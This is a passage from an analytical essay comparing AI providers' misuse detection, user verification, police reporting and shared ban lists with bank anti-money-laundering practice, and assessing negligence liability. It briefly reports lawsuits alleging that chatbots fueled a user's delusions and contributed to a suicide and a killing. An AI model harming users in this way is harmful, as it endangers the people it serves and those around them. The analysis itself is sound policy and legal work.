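| People | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Misusers | 1,200 | 100 |
| Misusers the detector finds | 1,188 | 99 |
| Innocent people it flags | About 6 million | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 6 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are more reliable in the tier because misusers are a thousand times as common there. That difference is plausible if a dangerous ability attracts people who want to misuse it.

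The number of flags determines how thoroughly the provider can investigate each one. Spending ten minutes on each of the 6 million flags would take a million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 500 people. In the tier, one reviewer could spend an hour on each of the 600 flags and finish in about four months. An hour is enough time to read the account's history and call the user's employer.

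Better detectors help, but not enough to close the gap. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images than before while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). A similar improvement in the example would still leave about 3 million innocent people flagged. For one flag in six to be correct among all users, the provider could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 200,000, instead of one in 200.

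Even a target of 0.5% of users is hard to meet, because Wybitul's 0.5% figure for wrongful refusals by existing classifiers is a share of queries, not users. If each query independently carried that risk, a user who sent 100 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

A second review removes many false flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags a conversation or account, trained staff read it in context, and the most serious cases are investigated further. If the staff were as accurate as the detector and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, the number of innocent people flagged would fall from 6 million to 30,000, and about one in 27 of the remaining flags would be right. But their mistakes would probably be related, since a thriller writer's realistic murder plot, for example, could fool both the software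 and the person reading it.

Close monitoring of the tier may also deter misusers. Suppose 90 of the 100 stay out because of the monitoring. The detector then finds about ten misusers and still flags 500 innocent people, so only about one flag in 50 is correct. Reviewers might conclude that the monitoring was hardly worth doing, although it had deterred nine in ten misusers. The ten who remained would probably be more careful than those who stayed out, so a 99% detection rate would be too optimistic for them.

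Whether the 90 are now harmless depends on where they went. If no other model could give them the ability, monitoring the tier has prevented the harm. If they switched to an open-weight model or a borrowed account, they may still do harm, and the provider can no longer see what they do. The provider also has to keep the restricted ability out of its ordinary service, which it can do by blocking individual requests. An innocent user whose request is blocked loses an answer but isn't investigated.

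### Comparing use with a declared purpose

Another advantage of a small tier is that its users have told the provider what they are working on. Feldman and colleagues base the monitoring in their scheme for biological design tools on these declarations. Software screens each design as the tool produces it, and the host can freeze any design that resembles part of a pathogen until someone has reviewed it. If a researcher had declared a project on influenza vaccines, the reviewer would expect sequences resembling viral proteins and release them. The reviewer would look more closely at the same sequences from someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes.

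A further layer of monitoring tracks each user over time, counting signals such as repeated flagged designs, unusual access patterns and departures from the stated research. Passing a threshold triggers a review, which a person must carry out before the host suspends anyone. Feldman and colleagues compare this with transaction monitoring in banks, where an alert starts an inquiry but doesn't necessarily stop the payment.

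The procedure carries over, but research is less predictable than a pensioner's bank account. A good scientist may change direction after one surprising result, so the host would need to let users quickly update their declared purpose, preferably with confirmation from the institution that vouched for them. Feldman and colleagues admit that their monitoring would have difficulty catching slow, careful misuse by someone with a real research post, because the harmful work might fit the declared project.

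Banks don't expect their checks to catch every criminal. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance who used to work at the payments company Stripe, describes the checks as a way of managing crime statistically (McKenzie, in *KYC and AML*). Several institutions each run checks that miss some crime, but most of the activity that matters should be caught by at least one of them. A drug gang makes hundreds of payments, so it has to pass these checks repeatedly. An AI provider has similar chances to catch a criminal who needs its model's help every day, but it may have only one chance to catch a trained virologist who needs a single answer.

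### Keeping records of what users said

McKenzie also explains why banks ask questions that few criminals would answer honestly. A drug dealer who wants an account has to lie in writing, and lying to a bank can be a serious crime. Years later, prosecutors may find the lie much easier to prove than the drug dealing.

An AI company can collect the same kind of evidence by saving each application for access to a restricted tier, including the applicant's stated purpose. This evidence would be less useful in court because lying to an AI company is not a specific offence, although ordinary fraud law might cover some cases. Legislators could make it an offence to lie in these applications without affecting ordinary users.

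The privacy objection to long retention is also weaker when the tier is small. Keeping conversations for five years, as FATF expects banks to do with their records, would affect 100,000 people in the example, or one user in 12,000. They would have agreed to it in return for a capability that other users don't have.

Banks' reports go into a government database that investigators can search without asking the bank, whereas conversations with a model stay with the company until someone asks for them. American agencies searched the reports held by FinCEN more than 63.9 million times in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. These counts reflect the difference in design, but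 they aren't directly comparable, because a search takes seconds and a request to a company usually needs legal papers.

### How investigators use banks' reports

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious transaction reports in the same year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Britain received 866,616 suspicious transaction reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. If an AI company passed on all 6 million of the hypothetical detector's false flags, it could more than double the number of reports of suspicious activity the US government has to read.

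Bank reports seem to help mainly with investigations that started for another reason. Criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a bank report about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened. That doesn't mean the report helped, since a suspect who once deposited $12,000 in cash would count. Only 11.7% of the cases began with a bank report. About nine in ten of those, or roughly 10% of all cases, began with a suspicious transaction report.

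Cash reports can still help investigators. According to IRS (2026), there was a cash report on the main suspect in two thirds of the investigations, and in 89% of those, at least one report combined several smaller transactions. The rule that makes banks add up deposits therefore produces records about people whom investigators later suspect.

The FBI arrested 5,957 people connected with bank reports that year. Suspects in five of its main programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious transaction reports, or 0.4% of the year's total (less if some reports count under two programmes). The other reports may still have been useful, because hundreds of other agencies search the database and a report can become important years later.

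Nobody has a complete count of how many bank reports investigators use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that police had used FinCEN's main search system to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure covers routine cash reports, and investigators may well read a larger share of the reports in which a bank explains a suspicion. According to CU Collaborate's *GAO*, FinCEN told the auditors that it couldn't give banks comprehensive feedback because it doesn't know how all the agencies use the banks' reports. An AI reporting scheme could avoid this problem by recording from the start what happened to each report.

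British firms can also ask the National Crime Agency for a legal defence before making a suspicious transaction. They made 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, and the system denied criminals a record £382.6 million, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). This part of the system is the most relevant to AI because the firm asks while the money is still in the account. Freezing a design until someone reviews it works the same way, except that the host's own staff decide.

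### Where an AI company can send a report

Reporting works in finance because a government unit receives the reports, the law protects banks that report in good faith, and banks may not warn the customer. In late 2026, whether AI has similar arrangements depends on the kind of misuse.

| Misuse | Who receives reports in the US | Must the company report? | OpenAI's latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
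| Child sexual abuse material | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Yes | 126,597 reports, January–June 2026 |
| Threats of violence | Police or the FBI | No | Over 200 referrals worldwide, July–September 2026 |
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | No dedicated unit | No | None published |

Reporting of child abuse material comes closest to the financial system. The law defines what companies must report, and a national centre passes the reports to the police. Such material is also unusually suited to mass reporting, because an abusive image is illegal whatever the user says it is for, whereas a request for attack code may be legal or criminal depending on its purpose.

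OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of violence to other people. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't break down these referrals by country, type of threat or result. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't listed the figures the reports will contain.

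One referral concerned a man in Florida who had written to ChatGPT about killing a former girlfriend. The FBI passed the conversations to the local sheriff, whose detectives compared them with text messages the man had sent to the woman. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Another referral went through the FBI to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of planning to kill his son. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's side of the conversations. A bank's report can also be incomplete, but leaving out a chatbot's replies can change the meaning of what the user wrote.

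Huxiu notes that the US Stored Communications Act allows companies to disclose users' data in an emergency but doesn't require it. This gives a company some legal protection when somebody seems about to be killed. It is poorly suited to a virologist whose questions have become more worrying over three months, which is the kind of case a bank would put in a suspicious transaction report.

On June 30, 2026, when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and other national security risks. It promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant bypasses of its safeguards or patterns of misuse, to give the government its threat reports before publication, and to take part in a new clearinghouse run by several agencies. These commitments don't require the company to name individual customers. The clearinghouse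 deals with software flaws, so it can't replace a unit that receives reports about people.

According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also reported two users to the police within six weeks, without having published a threshold for doing so.

AI companies face no general ban on warning users, though a court can forbid it in a particular case. ChatGPT now warns people who ask for material that sexualises children, directs them to support and suspends their account for 24 hours. A warning may do more good than a secret report when the person might still stop, but it would alert a spy to abandon the account.

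### The case for a legal duty to report

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police. Detection had worked, since the company's software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. But the staff decided that the conversations didn't show credible and imminent planning, the company's threshold for a referral to the police.

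In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not referred the account to the police. The company had since loosened its criteria, because a user planning an attack may not mention its target, means and timing, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria (O'Leary, 2026). The letter doesn't include an estimate of how many other accounts would be referred under the new criteria. Very few people who write about violence commit a mass killing, so nearly all the extra referrals would concern people who were never going to commit one.

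Canada's government introduced a bill in June that would make AI companies report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general complained that the bill contained no duty to report violent content itself (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

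Such a duty might not have changed the outcome. The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a threshold set by law would probably differ little from the one OpenAI said it already had. A much lower threshold would raise the privacy problem. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, warns that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and would apply only once harm was close.

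The experience of banks also suggests that a company will report nearly everything if it can be punished for failing to report but never for reporting unnecessarily. A reporting duty limited to restricted tiers would avoid most of this. It would cover few people, the reports could compare what users declared with what they did, and a small government unit with scientific staff could read them all.

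### Closing an account

Closing an account works best against someone who needs continuing service and can't easily get another account. On ordinary AI services, getting another account is often easy. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name. The distillers' proxy networks replaced banned accounts.

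Closing an account is a weak safeguard if the banned user can return with a new email address. It is much stronger in a restricted tier that requires an identity document, a hardware key and confirmation from an employer, because the user would have to impersonate someone else to get back in.

Closing an account can also hinder an investigation, because the provider sees no further activity and the user knows that something is wrong. Banks sometimes keep a suspicious account open at the request of the police, who want to see where the money goes next. An AI company that did this with full access would keep supplying the dangerous ability. It could instead leave the account open and secretly send its sensitive requests to a weaker model. Anthropic already sends many of Fable's flagged questions to a weaker model, though it does so openly. An attentive user might notice the drop in quality,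 but even a few days could help investigators work out who else is involved.

### Sharing warnings between companies

A ban by one company achieves little if the user can quickly switch to a competitor. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose shared exclusion lists. When one host withdraws access because of misuse, the person or institution would appear on a list that other hosts can consult. They argue that this would also help hosts that hesitate to ban a customer because they fear losing business to a rival. A listed university could lose access to most biological AI tools instead of just one host's.

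AI companies already exchange some warnings. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. These arrangements help a company recognise an attack. A registry of banned customers would go further by encouraging companies to refuse people for what they did elsewhere.

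American banks have a more limited system. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, and protects them from liability when they follow its rules. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal year 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned such sharing in their suspicious transaction reports. About 65,480 reports mentioned it, or 1.4% of the total. Actual use must be higher, since some sharing goes unmentioned, but legal permission alone doesn't make sharing routine.

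A shared list also spreads one company's mistakes to the others. In the restricted tier, the detector flagged 99 misusers and about 500 innocent people. If human reviewers confirmed all the misusers and cleared 95% of the innocent people, about 25 innocent people would still go on the list, making up about a fifth of it. If five companies followed the list, each of those people would lose access to all five companies' models instead of one, and the later refusals might look like independent confirmation of the first.

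A listed person therefore needs a way to appeal. OpenAI lets users challenge its bans. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, but that isn't enough once other hosts rely on that host's decision. The company that listed the person would have to explain why, have someone new review the decision, and tell every other company if it was wrong. Finance keeps suspicion reports secret, which conflicts with a right to appeal because people can't contest an accusation they don't know about. Companies could tell users about a ban and its general reason while keeping any report to the police confidential.

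Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree not to serve someone, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The risk is greatest when the excluded customer is also a competitor. For example, if American developers jointly refused to deal with Moonshot because of distillation, they would have both a security reason and a commercial one, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

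The companies can reduce this risk by sharing facts but deciding independently. An entry might record that an account used a forged biosafety certificate on a certain date, without recommending a refusal. Legislators could also clarify the law. A 2015 US law protected companies from antitrust and other legal claims when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks, and required them to remove personal details unrelated to the threat. A list of banned customers consists mainly of personal details, so it would need its own law, with rules on evidence, appeals and how long an entry lasts.

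## What the comparison can prove in a negligence case

Without such laws, it may fall to a court to decide, after an attack, whether an AI company should have checked the attacker more carefully. The victims would probably sue for negligence, and their lawyers might point out that a bank would have asked who the customer was and what the account was for. To win, they would have to prove four elements:

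1. **Duty.** The company owed them a duty to take reasonable care.
2. **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
3. **Causation.** The breach caused the injury, and the connection is close enough for the law to recognise.
4. **Damage.** They suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation.

Negligent entrustment is a form of negligence in which someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is unfit to have it. In 1997, for example, Florida's supreme court held that Kmart could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. Kmart couldn't avoid liability just because the customer pulled the trigger, since the risk that he would shoot someone was what made the sale careless.

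A woman brought an entrustment claim against OpenAI in April 2026. Her complaint, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee restored it the next day. In November she told the company that he was using ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing. The police arrested him in January. Her claim depends on what OpenAI knew about one man, so it would be much harder to make about a user who had never been flagged or reported. A bank-style identity check would have added little, because she had already given OpenAI his name.

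### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

Lawyers often try to prove or disprove breach by showing what others in the same business do. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. The tugs' owner could say that hardly any of its competitors supplied radios either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held the owner responsible anyway, because a reliable radio cost little and offered great protection. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, so "Courts must in the end say what is required".

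Whether an AI company's competitors check their customers can't by itself decide a negligence case for either side. Bank practice is weaker evidence than the practice of other AI companies, because banks face different risks and are legally required to check customers. Their procedures reflect what governments have demanded, which may differ from what a careful business would choose to pay for.

Hand noted that only one tug line supplied radios, so the practices of even a few careful companies can be useful evidence. In cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification programmes should help a claimant more than any bank's practices.

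A claimant can still use bank practice to answer a company that says it is impractical to identify large numbers of customers. Bank practice is much less useful for showing that identification would have prevented the harm. The defendant's expert could cite the estimates that authorities recover about 1% of criminal money or less, and the claimant's expert would have to reply that recovery isn't the only purpose of the checks.

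### Fraud victims usually can't sue the bank

The comparison can also weaken a negligence claim, because in the United States people who lose money to a bank's dishonest customer usually can't sue the bank for failing to check that customer.

The best-known decision concerns Nicholas Cosmo, who had a fraud conviction and was barred from working with investment brokers. Between 2003 and 2009, his company took about $400 million from investors for short-term business loans. It lent only about $25 million and paid early investors with later investors' money. The investors alleged that Bank of America had stationed an employee in the company's offices and overlooked suspicious transfers. They also sued MF Global, a commodities broker that had opened trading accounts for Cosmo without investigating. Cosmo lost $80 million through those accounts.

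In *Clarke v. Cosmo* (2010), usually cited as *In re Agape Litigation*, Judge Spatt assumed the investors' allegations were true but still dismissed their negligence claims. Under New York law, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty directly to them, and a general duty to society is not enough. Banks ordinarily have no duty to protect non-customers from deliberate wrongs by the banks' customers. The investors also relied on the monitoring rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Spatt said the Act gives private people no right to sue, and he saw "no sound reason" to base a duty of care on it.

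The ruling on MF Global is the closest parallel to a failure to check an AI user. Spatt held that MF Global's failure to inquire about Cosmo could not support a claim, even if a cursory inquiry would have revealed his ban, because the investors had not done business with MF Global.

A federal court in Iowa had reasoned the same way in Armstrong v. American Pallet Leasing (2009). It held that neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor the Patriot Act gives private people a right to sue, so neither imposes a duty of care towards them. Asset Search Blog (2010) cites the decision to support its statement that only the government can seek damages under the Bank Secrecy Act. The blog was discussing a suit against Wachovia by apparent victims of an investment fraud. A month earlier, Wachovia had agreed to forfeit $110 million. The government could penalise a bank for weak controls, but fraud victims had no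 claim under the same law.

Courts still follow the rule that a bank owes a non-customer no duty of care. In *Zhao v. Tradego Forex Exchange* (2025), a federal court in Washington state called the rule "axiomatic", although the claimant alleged that the bank knew about the fraud. A Tennessee claimant who cited anti-money-laundering rules also lost, according to Burr & Forman's *Federal District Court*, a summary by the bank's own lawyers.

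Some victims of Ponzi schemes have tried to get around the rule by arguing that the bank could have foreseen the fraud from the warning signs it must look for under the Bank Secrecy Act (Bloomberg BNA, 2012). Others accuse the bank of aiding the fraud, but that claim requires actual knowledge. Riker's *New York Federal Court Holds Banks Were Not Liable for Ponzi Scheme* quotes a ruling that even a "forest of red flags" doesn't prove such knowledge. Cosmo's investors also made this claim and lost again in 2011.

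Some decisions go the other way, at least in part:

- **Trust accounts.** In New York, a bank that has notice that a customer is diverting money held in trust for others must make reasonable inquiries and try to prevent it. Cosmo's accounts were ordinary deposit accounts, so this exception didn't apply.
- **Wisconsin.** Judge Peterson, in *Grad v. Associated Bank*, spoke of a bank's duty of care to a non-customer, but held that it doesn't extend to investigating customers for possible fraud.
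- **Alabama.** In Patrick v. Union State Bank (1996), an impostor used a woman's stolen identification to open an account and wrote bad cheques in her name. The state's supreme court held that the bank owed her a duty to take reasonable care over who was opening the account.

The Alabama case best supports requiring AI companies to check identities. But it protects the person whose name the impostor used, and that person is easy to identify in advance. A vaccine researcher whose stolen certificate got an impostor into a restricted tier would be in a similar position, but the people the impostor then harmed with a virus would not.

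A claimant who tells a court that an AI company should have acted like a bank therefore risks being told that a bank would not be liable. That answer isn't conclusive, because these decisions reject financial rules only as a source of duty. A court that finds a duty elsewhere can still consider bank practice when deciding what care was reasonable. Claimants could also argue that fraud victims lost only money and that courts give people more protection against physical injury. However, Spatt's statement of the rule about non-customers goes back to a case about the September 11 attacks, so courts have not confined it to financial losses.

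### Other sources of a duty

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. The judge held that the mother's allegations about releasing the chatbot met this test. The test is much easier to satisfy than New York's, which requires a duty to a particular person.

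Her complaints included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about such design choices, rather than about the ideas in the conversations. The age check seems to be the closest an AI ruling has come to customer due diligence. But the decision only allowed the claims to proceed, and an age check protects the user, while KYC is meant to protect everyone else.

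A company may also take on a duty voluntarily. Under US tort law, someone who undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increases the danger or if people rely on the protection. In a case before the federal district court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, Chase argued that it had not taken on any duty to the public by identifying its customers, because federal law required it to identify them. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that harder to argue, since they set up their verification programmes voluntarily. If courts accepted that voluntary verification creates a duty, a company that verified its customers carelessly could face more liability than one that did not verify them at all.

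Claims on behalf of people harmed by a chatbot's users are now testing these arguments. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe a suit over a man who killed his mother after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which she had never used. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause or dismiss a federal suit over the deaths, but did not decide the question of duty. The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

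The complaint in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that the attacker's questions to ChatGPT, taken together, revealed a plan (CyberScoop quotes the passage). OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The parties disagree about whether anyone could have recognised a crime from separate requests, which is much the same question as in the password thief's case.

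The Tumbler Ridge suits involve clearer warnings, because OpenAI had reviewed the attacker's account and banned it. British Columbia alleges that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

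CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a judge ordered the release of most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, leaving those about weapons and explosives for later. The order will give the public unusually detailed evidence of what OpenAI could see. It does not decide whether OpenAI should have acted on that evidence, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer must verify its users before giving them access.

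A free speech defense may defeat some of these claims. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that US courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers liable in negligence when a film, song or game inspired someone to cause harm, and argues that the same principles should cover AI output. The judge in the Character Technologies case was not prepared to call a chatbot's output speech at that early stage of the case. A claim about missing identity checks might be less vulnerable, because it concerns who received an answer rather than what the answer contained. But a law that requires people to identify themselves before reading something also restricts speech.

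### The five differences in court

The differences between money and AI capability mostly affect breach and causation.

| Difference | Element | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs contain the conversation but may not last | Breach | A surviving log can prove what the company knew, while a deleted one leaves the claimant with little |
| Nobody can take an answer back | Breach, damage | A reasonable company takes more care before giving access, because a court can only award compensation afterwards |
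| Misuse costs little | Breach | A small bill is no warning sign, so a company isn't careless for overlooking it |
| Other models may give the same help | Breach, causation | A check prevents less harm, and the attack might have happened anyway |
| Outputs are hard to trace | Causation | The claimant may be unable to prove which company's model the attacker used |

The effect of substitutes on breach is easiest to see in numbers.

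### When a cheap check stops paying

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. Hand, who had also decided the case of the tugs, proposed that an owner is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in the probability.

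Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted tier and an identity check costs $2 each. B is then $200,000. If the check lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000, it saves an expected $1 million, and a company that omits it is careless under the formula. But if misusers switch to other models and this removes nine tenths of the saving, the check saves only $100,000, which is less than it costs. The check would still be worth its cost if at least a fifth of the saving remained.

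These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the reduction in probability:

| The check lowers the chance of disaster by | Expected saving if nobody switches | Expected saving if nine tenths vanishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The check is worth $200,000 in the top row even after misusers switch, but in the bottom row it isn't worth that much whether or not they switch. Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster precisely enough to say which row is right, so each side would hire an expert to defend a different one.

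The example also leaves out several drawbacks and benefits of the check. Two dollars pays for a document check, but not for someone to phone an applicant's employer. An hour of expert review at $100 per applicant would bring the cost to $10 million. Applicants also lose some privacy, and those the company wrongly refuses can't use the model. But a check can prevent many smaller crimes, help the police find an attacker and give defenders time to prepare, and including those benefits could make it worthwhile again.

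A court would also have to decide which substitutes to count. *The T. J. Hooper* gives a judge a reason to ignore competitors' closed models, because counting them would let an industry set its own standard by doing nothing. That reasoning doesn't extend to open-weight models.

This kind of calculation faces a more basic objection in cases about speech. The Volokh Conspiracy cites an appeals court that considered weighing precautions against losses too vague a standard for restricting what people may publish.

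### If the attacker would have used another model

Even if skipping the check was careless, the victims in a civil case must usually show that the check would more likely than not have prevented the attack.

In the earlier invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the gated model and a 2% chance with the best ungated substitute. Of every five attacks that succeed with the gated model, about two would have succeeded with the substitute, so there is a 60% chance that a particular attack needed the gated model, and the victims pass the test. If the substitute gave the attacker a 3% chance, the figure would be 40% and the victims would get nothing, even though the company had still made a successful attack more likely.

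The check might also have failed to stop the attacker. If it would have caught 80% of such applicants, the 60% falls to 48%, just below what the victims need. So a modest weakness in the check and a mediocre substitute can together defeat a claim that neither would defeat alone.

The relevant substitute is the one available on the day of the attack. An equally good open-weight model released six months later is irrelevant to that attack, but it may defeat a claim about an attack that happens after its release. The comparison is easier to test when the substitute is an open-weight model, because experts for both sides can download the version that existed at the time and try the attacker's requests on it.

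Courts make an exception when two causes each suffice, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Neither person who carelessly started a fire can escape liability by blaming the other. But both fires reached the house, whereas the attacker never used the other model. A judge might still be reluctant to excuse a company whose model helped the attacker just because another model could have, and might require the company to prove that the substitute would have worked.

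### The best case for each side

The victims' best case would involve the impostor who applies for restricted virology help with a scan of a vaccine researcher's certificate. Suppose the company had classified this capability as dangerous and promised to verify applicants, but accepted the scan without calling the university. Suppose also that no open-weight model offered comparable help, the company logged what the impostor received, and people died. The victims could rely on the company's promises and on its competitors' stricter procedures. Bank practice would only help them show that confirming a document with its issuer is an ordinary thing to ask of a business.

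The company would have its strongest case with the password thief, who used an ordinary account, asked three harmless questions and could have got the same answers from a model on a home computer. The company had no warning. An identity check would not have distinguished the thief from an IT manager, and a bank would probably have opened an account for the thief too.

The Tumbler Ridge claims fall between these two. OpenAI had a warning that few defendants have, but the victims' main complaint is that it didn't alert the police, so it matters less what another model could have done. If the claims reach trial, a court may have to decide what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.
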